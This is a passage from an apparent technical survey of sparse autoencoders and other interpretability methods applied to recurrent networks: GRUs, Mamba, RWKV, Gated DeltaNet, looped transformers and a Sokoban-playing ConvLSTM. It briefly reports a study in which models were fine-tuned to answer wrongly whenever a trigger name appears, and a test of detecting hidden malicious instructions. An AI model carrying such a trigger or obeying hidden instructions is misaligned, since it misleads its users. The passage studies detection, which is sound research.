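Each token has one learned vector $e$, which is the same at every position. Only the scale $s_j$ depends on the position, through the learned vectors $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$. The table gives the share of edits that produced the intended sequence.

| Hidden units | Dimensions for each position | Dimensions for each adjacent pair | Magnitude for each position |
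|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

When Csordás and colleagues fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, the magnitude edit's accuracy fell to 21 per cent, so the edit depends on learning how the scale changes with position.

These states are called onion representations because the network reads them by peeling off one layer at a time. The first token has the largest scale, so the output layer picks it out. The network then receives that token as its next input and subtracts the token's contribution from the state, leaving the second token as the strongest.

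The magnitude edit also works on the large networks, even though they have separate dimensions for each position. Csordás and colleagues suggest that this is because the large networks' gates also close in order, which a flexible set of scales can imitate. So the magnitude edit's success alone does not establish an onion. The case for the small networks also depends on the failure of the linear edits, and on a test of what other networks could decode from the final state at size 64. A linear decoder and an MLP both failed to recover the whole sequence in one pass, but decoders that fed each decoded token back in before decoding the next succeeded. The linear edits did work on equally small networks trained without receiving their own outputs, so the method can handle a small state.

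### What a dictionary finds in an onion

Suppose two symbols have perpendicular unit directions $a$ and $b$, and the network scales the first token by 1 and the second by 0.5. It then stores the sequence "ab" as $a + 0.5b$ and "ba" as $0.5a + b$. A dictionary with only $a$ and $b$ as atoms reconstructs both states exactly, with the codes (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). But both atoms are active in both codes, so a list of active atoms does not give the order. A researcher might also read the coefficient of 0.5 as weak evidence that a symbol is present, when the symbol is certainly present and the coefficient shows that it came second.

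The four possible sequences of two tokens have these codes:

| Sequence | Coefficient of $a$ | Coefficient of $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| aa | 1.5 | 0 |
| ab | 1 | 0.5 |
| ba | 0.5 | 1 |
| bb | 0 | 1.5 |

These four points lie on a straight line, in the order of the table. A threshold halfway along the line separates the sequences that start with "a" from those that start with "b", so a linear reader can recover the first token. The second token alternates along the line (a, b, a, b), so no weighted sum with a single threshold can recover it. Once the first token's contribution is removed, the remainder is either $0.5a$ or $0.5b$, so the second token is easy to read.

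Premise 1, that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, is literally true of this state. That is not enough for researchers' purposes, because no single direction represents "a is in second place". Setting a coefficient to zero, the usual edit, has the same limitation. It removes "b" from "ab", but it removes both tokens from "bb", and it can never swap two tokens.

A larger dictionary could learn a separate atom for each ordered pair. The atoms for "ab" and "ba" would overlap by 0.8. With 30 symbols, the dictionary would need 900 atoms for pairs and about 20 trillion for sequences of nine tokens.

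An SAE may also drop the inner layers of the onion. If the scale halved at every position, the ninth token would have 1/256 of the first token's scale. Leaving it out would add only about 1/65,000 of the first token's squared length to the reconstruction error, so training would barely penalize the omission, even though the network can't finish the sequence without that token. The differences in scale may be less extreme in real networks, since different channels can use different scales.

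### From small GRUs to larger models

Onions are probably rare in large models. The repeat task has 270 combinations of symbol and position. Edits to the dimensions for single positions mostly fail with 256 hidden units but mostly succeed with 512, so the networks seem to use separate directions once they have room for them. Onions also suit a task in which the network reads its memory in a fixed order. A language model needs to retrieve any item at any time, and Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that onions can't provide this kind of general storage.

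Csordás and colleagues reply that large language models also have far more features than dimensions, so they may face the same pressure to compress. The researchers suspect onions could appear in other gated networks, in transformers and in state-space models (a family of recurrent models that includes Mamba), but did not test any of these.

The most direct evidence from a larger recurrent model favours linear storage. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), Ensign and Garriga-Alonso studied how Mamba-370m completes texts about three friends, such as one in which Lauren and Isaac give a necklace to the third, Lucas, whom the model has to name. Using averages of activations, they overwrote one name with another at layer 39, and the model's answer changed accordingly. This suggests that the layer stores names along directions. However, a name had a different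 representation in the first sentence than in the second, so the feature's direction depended on where the name occurred. The task also involves only a few names, so it does not come close to testing the model's capacity.

The GRU result is therefore best taken as proof that a dictionary can reconstruct a state perfectly and still leave out part of its meaning. It gives little evidence of how often this happens in models people use.

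### Features shared by Pythia and Mamba

If recurrence changed features a great deal, SAEs trained on a recurrent model should find different features from SAEs trained on a transformer. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2024) compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, a recurrent model. The two are similar in size, were trained on the same data, and use the same tokenizer. Wang and colleagues trained a separate SAE with 24,576 atoms on the residual stream after each layer of each model. They then ran both models on a million tokens of web text and, for each Pythia feature, searched all of Mamba's features for the one whose activity correlated with it most strongly.

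The best correlation averaged 0.74. When Wang and colleagues repeated the search in a second Pythia model trained from a different random seed, the average was 0.76. With a second set of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model, it was 0.81. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the correlation only slightly more than changing the seed did. The same search with single neurons found almost no similarity between Pythia and Mamba. Matching features also tended to appear at the same relative depth, and the results held for RWKV, another recurrent language model.

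The small gap may slightly understate the effect of the architecture. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, so the search through Mamba had twice as many candidates, and a larger pool raises the best score.

The closest matches are the least informative, because pairs with correlations near 1 mostly respond to a single token, such as a particular suffix or punctuation mark. More than 30 per cent of Pythia's features had a match above 0.95. For features with more complex meanings, most of the best correlations were between 0.3 and 0.8, often because two features shared a theme but differed in which examples activated them most. Any model that reads the same tokens could yield single-token features, and Bricken and colleagues, using an SAE, found many of them even in a transformer with random weights. Wang and colleagues did not include a random model in their comparisons, so it is unclear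 how much of the 0.74 reflects what the two models learned.

The match also covers only the layers' outputs, since Wang and colleagues did not train SAEs on Mamba's recurrent state. When they edited that state, they found a difference from transformers. They used texts in which tokens A and B appear as a pair and A later appears again, so that the model should predict B. Mamba relied mainly on the state of layer 17, and information about the pair entered that state one token late, at the position after B. Each Mamba layer contains a short convolution that mixes a token with the three before it, and this convolution carried A and B forward. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found the same delay in the larger Mamba, where the convolution in layer 39 moves names one position forward. Neither team knows why the delay happens.

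This delay could mislead anyone labelling features of the state. An atom that stores the name "Lucas" might become active on whatever word follows the name, so its top examples would be unrelated words. Researchers would need to check the preceding tokens before calling such an atom uninterpretable.

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) report a much stronger match in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*. They compared one middle layer of Mamba-130m with one of Pythia-70m on ten million tokens of Wikipedia. They measured the match between features by Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. They classify 99.98 per cent of Mamba's 12,288 features as aligned with a Pythia feature.

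Nagaraj and colleagues set the similarity threshold for "aligned" at 0.35 after looking at the scores. The best scores all lay between 0.234 and 0.412, so even the closest pair of features was active together on only 41 per cent of the tokens that activated either. If both models had clean features for single tokens, as in Wang and colleagues' study, some pairs should score close to 1. Nagaraj and colleagues also have no baseline from random pairs. Two unrelated features that were each active on 52 per cent of tokens would reach 0.35 by chance. SAE features are usually much rarer than that, but a baseline would show whether the scores exceed chance.

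The dictionaries also differ in size. Pythia's has 32,768 features, 2.7 times as many as Mamba's, which inflates the scores by giving each Mamba feature more candidates to match. Mamba's smaller dictionary could also explain why some features combine unrelated patterns. One Mamba feature responds to slashes in web addresses, hyphens and capital letters in foreign words, while its closest match in Pythia responds only to line breaks after times of day in tables. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba combines unrelated patterns because its memory is limited, but a dictionary with too few features would also combine them. They acknowledge both problems and present their explanation as a hypothesis. Their study adds little to Wang and colleagues' evidence, which came from dictionaries of equal size.

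### Steering, lenses and probes

Other interpretability methods depend on directions in activation space but not on dictionaries. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three of them on Mamba and RWKV.

The steering vector was the average activation for answers that show a behaviour minus the average for answers that do not, and a multiple of it was added to the model's activations during generation. Across seven behaviours, the largest change in probability was about 0.15 for a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model and 0.2 for a similar transformer trained on the same text. Steering changed sycophancy very little in either model. A larger RWKV model responded less than the transformer Llama 2 but more consistently.

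Recurrent models can be steered through their state as well as their activations, and Paulo and colleagues applied the same subtraction to the state. Adding a vector to RWKV's state once, just before its reply, made it write a whole story in French. Steering the state and the activations together had slightly more effect than steering either alone, but less than the sum of their separate effects. This is probably because a change to the activations also changes the state, so the two edits partly overlap.

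The other two methods also transferred. The tuned lens trains a small linear map at each layer to predict the model's final output from that layer's activations. Its predictions improved steadily with depth, as they do in transformers. Paulo and colleagues also fine-tuned models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes trained on prompts without "Bob" could recover the correct answers from a Mamba model's activations even when the model answered wrongly.

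These results support the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis in recurrent language models, since they show that some important information lies along directions. They give less support to dictionary learning, which also requires a few such directions to add up to the whole activation.

### A dictionary for a matrix state

Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, trained dictionaries on the recurrent state itself. In Gated DeltaNet, this state is a matrix, and each token adds an update $\beta_t k_t v_t^\top$ to it, called a write. An ordinary SAE can process the matrix if it is first flattened into a vector, but each atom would then have 16,384 numbers and could mix several writes. Young instead made each atom a rank-one matrix $v_i w_i^\top$, which has the same shape as a write and takes only 256 numbers to specify.

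The main experiments used Qwen3.5-0.8B. Each TopK SAE learned to reconstruct the state of one head. In the main example, only 316 of the SAE's 2,048 atoms were ever active on held-out text.

An atom has the same shape as a write, so it can replace one. At tokens where the SAE was active, Young replaced the model's write with the atom that had the largest coefficient, multiplied by that coefficient, and let the model continue. Young scored the result by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities moved from those of the unedited run. Young compared this replacement with deleting the write and with inserting a random atom multiplied by the same coefficient. The replacement gave a lower divergence than deletion at 92.4 per cent of 4,851 positions. The table gives the median divergence in each of the three layers, where lower is better.

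| Layer | Learned atom | Write deleted | Random atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 |
| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 |

On Mamba-2, where Young adapted the atoms to a different form of update, the atom beat deletion at 88.1 per cent of 2,500 positions.

Deletion is a weak baseline. A replacement wins if it is even slightly better than nothing, and it need not resemble the original closely. Let $W$ be the model's write and $A$ its replacement, with a cosine similarity of $c$ between them. The replacement is closer to the write than an empty matrix is whenever

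$$\|A\| < 2c\,\|W\|$$

In the better-aligned of Young's two groups of atoms, the typical cosine with the write was 0.26. An atom with that cosine is closer to the write than a zero vector is, as long as its size is below 52 per cent of the write's, but even at the ideal size it leaves 93 per cent of the squared error. Closeness in the state is not the same as closeness in the output, but Young's results suggest that an atom can win with little resemblance to the write. The poorly aligned atoms won 89.0 per cent of the time, compared with 91.4 per cent for the better-aligned ones. On Mamba-2, an atom's rate of winning had no relation to its cosine with the write.

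One poorly aligned atom, for example, beat deletion 93 per cent of the time at its normal, small coefficient. When Young enlarged it to the full size of the model's write, the divergence rose to 13 times that of deletion, while well-aligned atoms of the same size still beat deletion.

The medians in the table are more informative than the win rates. The atom removed about 63 per cent of the divergence that deletion caused in layer 9, but only 27 and 29 per cent in layers 1 and 17. The random atom did worse than deletion, so the direction of a replacement matters. A harder test would insert the model's average write, or its write for a similar token elsewhere.

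Young tested one strong alternative, a flattened SAE whose atoms are reduced to their best rank-one approximation. In layer 9 of Gated DeltaNet, the flattened SAE beat deletion at 91.4 per cent of positions and WriteSAE at 91.3 per cent, so WriteSAE's special shape gave no advantage there. The shape helped on Mamba-2, where WriteSAE scored 82.9 per cent in that comparison and the flattened SAE 76.3 per cent. On RWKV-7 both methods were near chance.

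The method also failed on a larger model. In the head that Young tested in Qwen3.5-4B, atoms beat deletion at only 48 per cent of 600 positions, although the SAE rebuilt the state with about a quarter of the error seen in the smaller model. Good reconstruction therefore did not produce faithful features, meaning atoms that could replace what the model writes.

Attempts to change behaviour by editing the state had mixed results. Young erased one atom's contribution at 150 positions where it was active, and the log-probability of the token it promotes fell by a median of 0.116. Editing the state at positions where the atom was inactive had no significant effect. In the 4B model, strengthening ten features per head that are active at the ends of sentences reduced line breaks from 16.8 to 11.2 per 400 tokens, while strengthening random features did not. A similar edit to proper-noun features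 in another head had no effect.

The most striking edit used a formula instead of learned atoms. Young derived the formula to predict how a small addition to the state changes a token's score. It multiplies how much of the addition survives forgetting, how strongly a later query reads it, and how far it points towards the token. Young used it to choose a direction for a target token, then wrote that direction into three successive positions at three times the normal size. Among tokens that the model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th, the share that appeared in the continuation rose from 33 to 100 per cent. This shows that a researcher can steer the model through its state, but it is not evidence for the dictionary. The formula failed on Mamba-2 and in the 4B model.

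When Young retrained the SAE from another random seed, fewer than 1 per cent of atoms recurred (with a cosine above 0.9), although the number of atoms in each group was fairly stable. This is an extreme case of a problem that affects SAEs generally. An individual atom is therefore a poor candidate for a unit of the model's memory, even if it passes the replacement test.

### Dictionaries that use time

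An SAE that codes each time step separately ignores information carried over from earlier steps, in a recurrent state or, to a lesser degree, in a transformer's activations. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found in *Priors in Time* that the activations for the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80 per cent of the variance in a language model's current activation. They also show that the standard SAE loss amounts to assuming that codes at different times are independent and equally sparse. In the models they studied, activations became more complex as a text went on, so a fixed number of active atoms may be enough early on but too few later.

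Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, uses attention to predict each activation from the earlier ones and applies a sparse code only to the remainder. The predicted part follows slow changes, such as the division of a story into events, and the sparse part describes what is new at each token.

In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) keep the ordinary encoder but change the training. They reserve 20 per cent of the features for slowly changing content and add a loss term that encourages similar values for these features on adjacent tokens and different values in different texts. The second requirement discourages features that never change, which would satisfy the first perfectly. On the transformers Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, the reserved features identified the subject of a text better than ordinary SAE features, and reconstruction was almost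 as accurate.

A fixed division into slow and fast features may not suit every model. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let training choose how long each feature lasts. If $a_j^{(t)}$ is the encoder's value for feature $j$ at token $t$, the decoder receives a running average

$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j h_j^{(t-1)} + (1 - \lambda_j)\,a_j^{(t)}$$

A single burst of activity fades to half its strength in about seven tokens with $\lambda_j = 0.9$, and in about 69 with $\lambda_j = 0.99$. On the same two transformers, most of the learned features faded quickly and a few lasted much longer. Reconstruction was about as good as for standard SAEs. The slowest features identified the current subject nearly as well as features chosen using subject labels.

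Luo and colleagues trained Bhalla and colleagues' design on Pythia for comparison. The features meant to change slowly changed more abruptly than the others, the opposite of what Bhalla and colleagues had reported. The two studies agreed on Gemma. The fixed division between slow features and the others may therefore be sensitive to details of training.

A dictionary with its own memory raises the same worry as a powerful encoder, because the SAE may keep a feature active after the network has stopped representing it. Luo and colleagues have some evidence against this. Even with an ordinary SAE, the model's activations stayed aligned with a feature's direction for some time after the feature had been active, and this alignment faded faster in texts made of shuffled sentences. They also tested whether a model could detect malicious instructions hidden in a document that appeared up to 350 tokens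 earlier. Pushing the model's activations along directions from slow features changed its yes-or-no judgement more than pushing them along directions from ordinary SAEs.

Bhalla and colleagues and Luo and colleagues tested these methods only on transformers. The methods also seem well suited to gated recurrent networks, because the networks' update has almost the same form as the running average. But a fixed rate of decay makes older items fainter, so it would not fit the onion representations in Csordás and colleagues' small GRUs, where the oldest token is the strongest.

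### Looped transformers

Looped transformers are recurrent in that they pass each token through the same block of layers several times, so their steps are rounds of processing rather than positions in a text. Pooling activations across loops would be reasonable if each loop did the same job.

Shared weights do not ensure this. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) describes a small looped transformer that learned to follow an eight-step path through a graph in six loops, advancing faster in some loops than in others. However, Blayney and Arroyo (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that in many looped language models each layer settles towards its own fixed activation as the loops continue. In these models, pooling activations across loops would fill the training set with near copies from the later loops and include few samples from the early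 loops, where the activations still change.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, examined two larger models, Ouro and Huginn, without using a dictionary. For each layer, they measured how small changes in the activation affect a later layer, then averaged the results over many texts to get a linear map from the first layer to the later one. Ouro runs 48 layers four times, and Huginn repeats a block of four layers, which they ran 16 times in their experiments.

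Wang and Reid tested Ouro with a prompt about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. The idea of Italy appeared in the model's second and third loops, but the linear map between them did not carry it across. Wang and Reid attribute this to Ouro's training, which requires the output of every loop to be readable as a prediction of the next token. Each loop converts its results into that form, and the next loop recomputes its own internal version.

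Huginn has no such requirement, and the linear maps carried content for about two rounds. Pooling also has some support in this model, because maps that Wang and Reid fitted separately in different rounds, over the same distance, were nearly identical (cosine 0.9991). A direction therefore has nearly the same average effect on later layers whichever round it appears in, as weight tying would suggest.

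In Huginn, an edit had an effect only if Wang and Reid made it within about two rounds of the end. In Ouro, they had to repeat the edit in every remaining loop, because each new loop tended to restore the original content. A researcher who deleted a feature in just one of Ouro's loops could see almost no change in the output and wrongly conclude that the model does not use the feature.

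## A Sokoban-playing network that is both spatial and recurrent

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid and onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks to play Sokoban by trial and error, without giving them a model of the rules. Their best network solved 99 per cent of the easiest test levels. It also did better when it had extra time to compute before its first move.

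*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) trained a network of the same design and applied SAEs to it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) then worked out much of that network's algorithm without SAEs. Few other networks allow such a direct comparison between the features an SAE finds and how the network works.

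### Three layers that run three times per move

Guez and colleagues call the design a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent layer that uses gates to control what it stores and what it outputs. In a ConvLSTM, the state is a grid with channels, and each layer updates it by the rule

$$c' = f \odot c + i \odot j, \qquad h' = o \odot \tanh(c')$$

Here $c$ is an internal memory and $h$ is the hidden state that other layers use. Convolutions with 3-by-3-square windows compute the new content $i$ and the gates $f$, $j$ and $o$ from the encoded picture of the board, the layer below and the layer's own previous $h$.

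The DRC(3,3) has three such layers and runs them in sequence three times before each move. Each pass through the layers is called a tick. Every layer has 32 channels, so on a 10-by-10 board each layer's hidden state holds 3,200 numbers. After the third tick, an MLP takes the last layer's output and selects a direction. The network has 1.29 million parameters, most of them in this MLP.

Each of the network's three layers has its own weights, which it uses at every square, tick and move. This is about as good a case for pooling as weight tying can provide. However, the network receives an extra input that marks the edge of the board, so squares near the edge can behave differently. Some channels also change meaning between ticks. According to the 2025 study, one channel in the last layer marks the player's square at the first tick and signals a move to the left at the third. An SAE trained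 on all ticks together would have to give both meanings to one atom or separate them by context.

The choice of which part of the state to decompose with an SAE matters less here. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced $c$ with its average at the start of each move, performance fell by about 21 per cent. When they did the same to $h$, the network solved no levels. Most of what the network remembers therefore passes through $h$, which is the part the 2024 study decomposed with SAEs.

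### SAEs on single squares

Taufeeque and colleagues treated the 32 numbers at each square as one vector and trained a separate SAE for each layer. Each SAE had 512, 1,024 or 2,048 atoms (16, 32 or 64 times the number of channels) and used TopK with 4, 8, 12 or 16 active atoms. The researchers kept SAEs that explained over 90 per cent of the variance and had features they could interpret by eye.

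They list seven readable features from a last-layer SAE with eight active atoms. Four indicate the network's next move, and three mark targets or boxes. Each of the seven already existed as a single channel. The table gives F1 scores, in per cent, for how well each channel and SAE atom matched its label. For the moves, it also gives scores for linear probes trained on all the channels.

| Label | Channel | SAE atom | Probe |
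|---|---|---|---|
| Next move is up | 91.7 | 84.1 | 91.7 |
| Next move is down | 88.8 | 87.6 | 91.9 |
| Next move is left | 85.1 | 76.2 | 85.0 |
| Next move is right | 91.7 | 85.8 | 92.2 |
| Target | 97.8 | 98.0 | |
| Unsolved target or box | 92.8 | 90.7 | |
| Solved target | 93.0 | 91.6 | |

On average, the SAE's move features scored 5.9 percentage points lower than the channels. The probes barely improved on the channels, so no combination of channels could have added much for these labels.

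The SAE's lower scores come from missed cases. When an SAE move feature was active, it was right 96 per cent of the time on average, compared with 94 per cent for the channels. But it was active in only 74 per cent of the cases it should have marked, compared with 85 per cent for the channels. TopK could cause such misses, because an atom that ranks ninth at a square gets a coefficient of zero even if its signal is clear. Other atoms might also represent some of the missed cases.

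The SAE matched the channel on target squares, with an F1 score of 98.0 to the channel's 97.8. Targets never move, and every level has four of them, so this label is probably the easiest of the seven. The SAE also used two atoms where the network used one channel, which is positive on unsolved targets and boxes and negative on solved targets.

These results are partly a success for the SAE. Its loss does not favour atoms that lie along single channels, so it found these features from the data alone. The researchers also noticed the move features in the SAE before they saw that the channels already contained them. They used this knowledge to replace the MLP with a simple rule that pools move signals from all the squares. The network could then play on boards larger than 10 by 10, which its MLP could not process, and it solved 59 of 480 levels that were larger in both dimensions.

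### Features one square away from their objects

The target channel and its SAE atom both activate one square away from the target, so Taufeeque and colleagues corrected for this offset before scoring them. Without the correction, an almost perfect target detector would score very poorly.

Atoms one square wide cannot shift, so the offset must come from the network. In the 2025 study's list of offsets, about three-quarters of the 96 channels are displaced, nearly all by at most one square in each direction. This may be because the filters that first process the picture are four squares wide and so have no central square.

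Because of the offsets, the 32 numbers at one grid position do not all describe the same square of the board. One channel may describe the square itself, while another describes its neighbour. If a feature depended on two facts about the same square, those facts could be split between two vectors that a one-square SAE would never receive together. Researchers could avoid this by realigning the channels before training.

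### Probes for the network's plan

The SAE features in the table describe the board and the next move, but the network also represents moves much further ahead. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found such plans in a DRC(3,3) they trained separately on 8 by 8 boards. They trained linear probes on the internal memory $c$ to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either label could also be "never".

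Probes that read only the 32 numbers at a square did almost as well as probes that read a 3 by 3 block of squares. The larger block helped much more when the probes read the board instead of the network's memory. The network therefore stores each step of its plan mostly at the square where the step will happen. This is encouraging for one-square SAEs, since a single vector contains the information needed to find a step.

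Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network uses these plans. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and another 200 in which a box could be pushed along a short or a long route. The network normally chose the short route. They then added the probes' directions to the memory at selected squares, to mark the short route as "never" and start the long one. Doing this in the last layer made the network solve the level by the long route in 98.8 per cent of cases for the player and 80.6 per cent for the box. Adding random directions of similar size had the same effect in only 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of cases, respectively.

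Unlike an SAE, these probes needed labels chosen in advance. The labels were easy to guess here because a plan in Sokoban consists of moves and pushes.

### Path channels

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) found that the plan could be read without probes. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and classified 59 as *path channels*. A path channel for pushing boxes right, for example, is strongly active at the squares from which the network plans to push a box right. Twenty path channels describe box movements, ten describe player movements, and 29 combine several directions.

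Of the other 37 channels, eight represent the next move, eight mark targets and other objects, and 21 have no label. The researchers consider the unlabelled channels not very useful to the network, but these channels could contain features spread over several channels. An SAE would be a natural way to look for such features.

Some path channels represent the near future and others the more distant future. This is useful when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel holds the later push until the earlier one is over, and then the activity moves to a short-term channel. A feature such as "a box will be pushed down from here" can therefore change direction in activation space as the push approaches. An SAE would need at least two atoms for this feature, and their labels should include how soon the push will happen.

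To test the classification, Taufeeque and colleagues set the stored values of selected channels to zero at each move and let the network recompute them from the board and the remaining channels. On levels of medium difficulty, resetting the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while resetting the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Because the groups differ in size, they also reset 37 randomly chosen path channels, which reduced the solve rate by 41.3 per cent. The path channels therefore carry most of the information that the network needs to keep from one move to the next.

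They then edited channels according to their labels to make the network choose a different action. An edit counted as a success if it could produce any of the alternative actions. The table gives the success rates over 10,000 moves.

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that signal the next move at every square | 99.7% |
| Box and player path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
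| Player path channels | 53.2% |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Probe for player movement | 20.7% |

For boxes, the advantage of channels over the probe is small and within the reported uncertainty. It is much clearer for the player's movement, although those channels matter only when the player is not pushing a box. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the probes' lower scores to the fact that probes are trained for prediction. A probe can give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, and editing along its direction changes those channels too. SAE atoms could have the same problem because they are trained for reconstruction.

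According to the 2025 channel labels, the four move channels that matched SAE atoms (top row of the table) contain the network's final decision, not its plan. At the last tick, each has much the same value at every square because the network pools the signal over the whole board. The last layer also has at least four path channels for boxes, but none of the seven SAE features listed in 2024 describes a future push. It is unclear whether the SAE missed these features or the researchers did not recognise them.

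### How the kernels extend and prune a plan

The features are only part of the explanation. Taufeeque and colleagues also examined the kernels, the 3 by 3 sets of weights through which channels influence one another from one tick to the next. The algorithm they found has four main parts:

- **Starting.** Kernels that read the board activate path channels next to boxes, targets and the player.
- **Extending.** Other kernels copy activity from a square to the next square along its direction. Some extend paths forwards from boxes, and others extend them backwards from targets. The weights for continuing straight are larger than those for turning, so the network turns mainly when it cannot go on.
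- **Pruning.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which the same kernels pass back along a path. This erases the last few steps and allows another route to grow.
- **Choosing.** Short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another at the same square, much as overlapping atoms do in the locally competitive algorithm. The strongest direction remains.

Bush and colleagues had already described a similar search from both ends, based on how their probes' predictions changed over time. The kernel analysis shows which weights carry out the search.

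Two experiments support this explanation of how the network prunes plans and chooses between them. Taufeeque and colleagues searched 512 levels for moments when a plan faded beside a square with negative activity, then made that activity positive. This stopped the fading in 85 per cent of cases for long-term channels and 49 per cent for short-term channels, where competition between directions can also weaken a plan. They also removed the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, and both routes stayed active.

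The researchers also used their knowledge of the kernels to fix a failure on very large boards, where paths faded before they could connect a box to its target. They multiplied the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2, which made paths last longer, and the network solved a 40 by 40 level that it had previously failed.

The network sometimes switches between boxes to save steps, and the researchers do not know what determines when it switches. Moving the player by one square can also change the network's plan for no obvious reason.

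### What a dictionary of single squares leaves out

A one-square atom can represent one step of a path but not the whole path, which is represented only by the arrangement of active squares. A person can still see the path in the atom's activation map, as in a channel's map.

Wider atoms would not solve this. If a box can go straight, turn left or turn right after each push, a path of ten pushes has nearly 80,000 possible shapes. A dictionary with an atom for every shape would be enormous and would hide the fact that the network builds every path from the same few steps. Single steps are better units for this network, even though they do not describe a whole plan.

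The algorithm raises a different problem, because it lies in the weights that turn one state into the next. An SAE trains only on the states. Suppose an atom $d$ is active with strength $z$ at a neighbouring square, and $W_p$ is the part of a kernel that connects that relative position to a gate. The atom then adds

$$z\,W_p\,d$$

to the gate's input. If $d$ is a single channel, $W_p d$ is simply one column of the trained weights multiplied by a number, so researchers can read the connection directly. They could calculate the same product for any SAE atom. A good dictionary could therefore supply the terms in which to describe the algorithm, but someone would still have to analyse the kernels to find it.

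### Reasons not to generalise too far

This network may never have needed a dictionary, because it uses 20 channels for four directions of box movement and does not seem short of channels. Some of the duplication is useful, since it separates near from distant plans and helps paths grow faster. Even so, the network has much less to store per square than a language model has per token. The gates also act on each channel separately, which favours readable channels. The channels were already fairly clean features, so the SAE could at best relearn them.

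The SAE's settings were also unusual, because eight active atoms are a lot for a vector of 32 numbers. Any dictionary of 512 atoms in 32 dimensions has a coherence of at least 0.17, so the classical guarantee of a unique code covers at most three active atoms. Explaining over 90 per cent of the variance is not very impressive either, since by a rough calculation, matching pursuit with eight out of 512 *random* atoms would explain about 90 per cent of a random vector of this size. SAEs with fewer active atoms might have found cleaner features, or they might have missed even more.

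Selecting SAEs and features by eye could have biased the comparison in favour of channels. Features such as "the next move is up" are easy to recognise because they are simple, and simple features are the most likely to have their own channels. An SAE could improve on single channels by finding features that combine several of them, but these are harder to spot, especially for someone who does not yet know about path channels or their offsets.

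Taufeeque and colleagues also did not report any edits to SAE features, so it is unknown whether these features would control the network as well as channels or probes do.

The evidence also comes mostly from one game. The 2025 study found path channels and similar kernels in four more networks trained from different random seeds, so the result isn't specific to one training run. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applied probes for the player's moves to other recurrent Sokoban networks and found signs that a shallower network plans less within each move but catches up over the following moves. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a DRC that plays Mini PacMan and in a Sokoban network without recurrence. The post *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a simpler recurrent network that also spreads signals across a grid, closing off dead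 ends. These studies make it more likely that other networks plan in a similar way, but they do not test whether SAEs work on them.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The SAE's poor performance has two main explanations. One is that one-square SAEs are unsuited to networks that are both spatial and recurrent. The other is that this network had too little superposition for an SAE to be useful.

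A first step would be to repeat the SAE experiment on the same network, using what has been learned since. Researchers could align the channels, train on one tick at a time and vary the number of active atoms. They could then score every atom against future pushes in each direction, instead of selecting features by eye. Finally, they could edit the best atoms in the same 10,000 moves and compare the success rates with 86.3 per cent for box channels and 82.5 per cent for the box probe.

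But an SAE that did well in this test might still only have relearned the channels. A more decisive experiment would be to train DRC networks with fewer channels, perhaps 16 or eight per layer, until single channels no longer control the plan but linear probes still do. The plan would then still be represented along directions, but they could not be found by looking at single channels. If SAE atoms could steer these narrower networks about as well as the probes, the 2024 result would be mainly due to the original network not needing a dictionary. If they could not, even after careful tuning, the problem would more likely be the one-square SAEs.

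## Whether the features are faithful to the network

Nobody has reported editing the readable atoms in the Sokoban network's SAE, so we don't know whether they are faithful, meaning that the network uses them. Premise 4 offers an indirect argument that they are. SAEs have passed many tests on transformers, and if those tests show that the method finds what a network uses, researchers have some reason to trust its features in other networks.

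### Edits that work for the wrong reason

A feature is faithful if later parts of the unedited network use it and its label correctly describes what it contributes. Researchers mainly check this by editing the feature. The cleanest edits, such as those of Stevens and colleagues, change only that feature and keep the SAE's reconstruction error. As Lamsiyah and colleagues explain, leaving out the error would also delete everything the SAE had missed, so the output might change because of that loss rather than the change to the feature.

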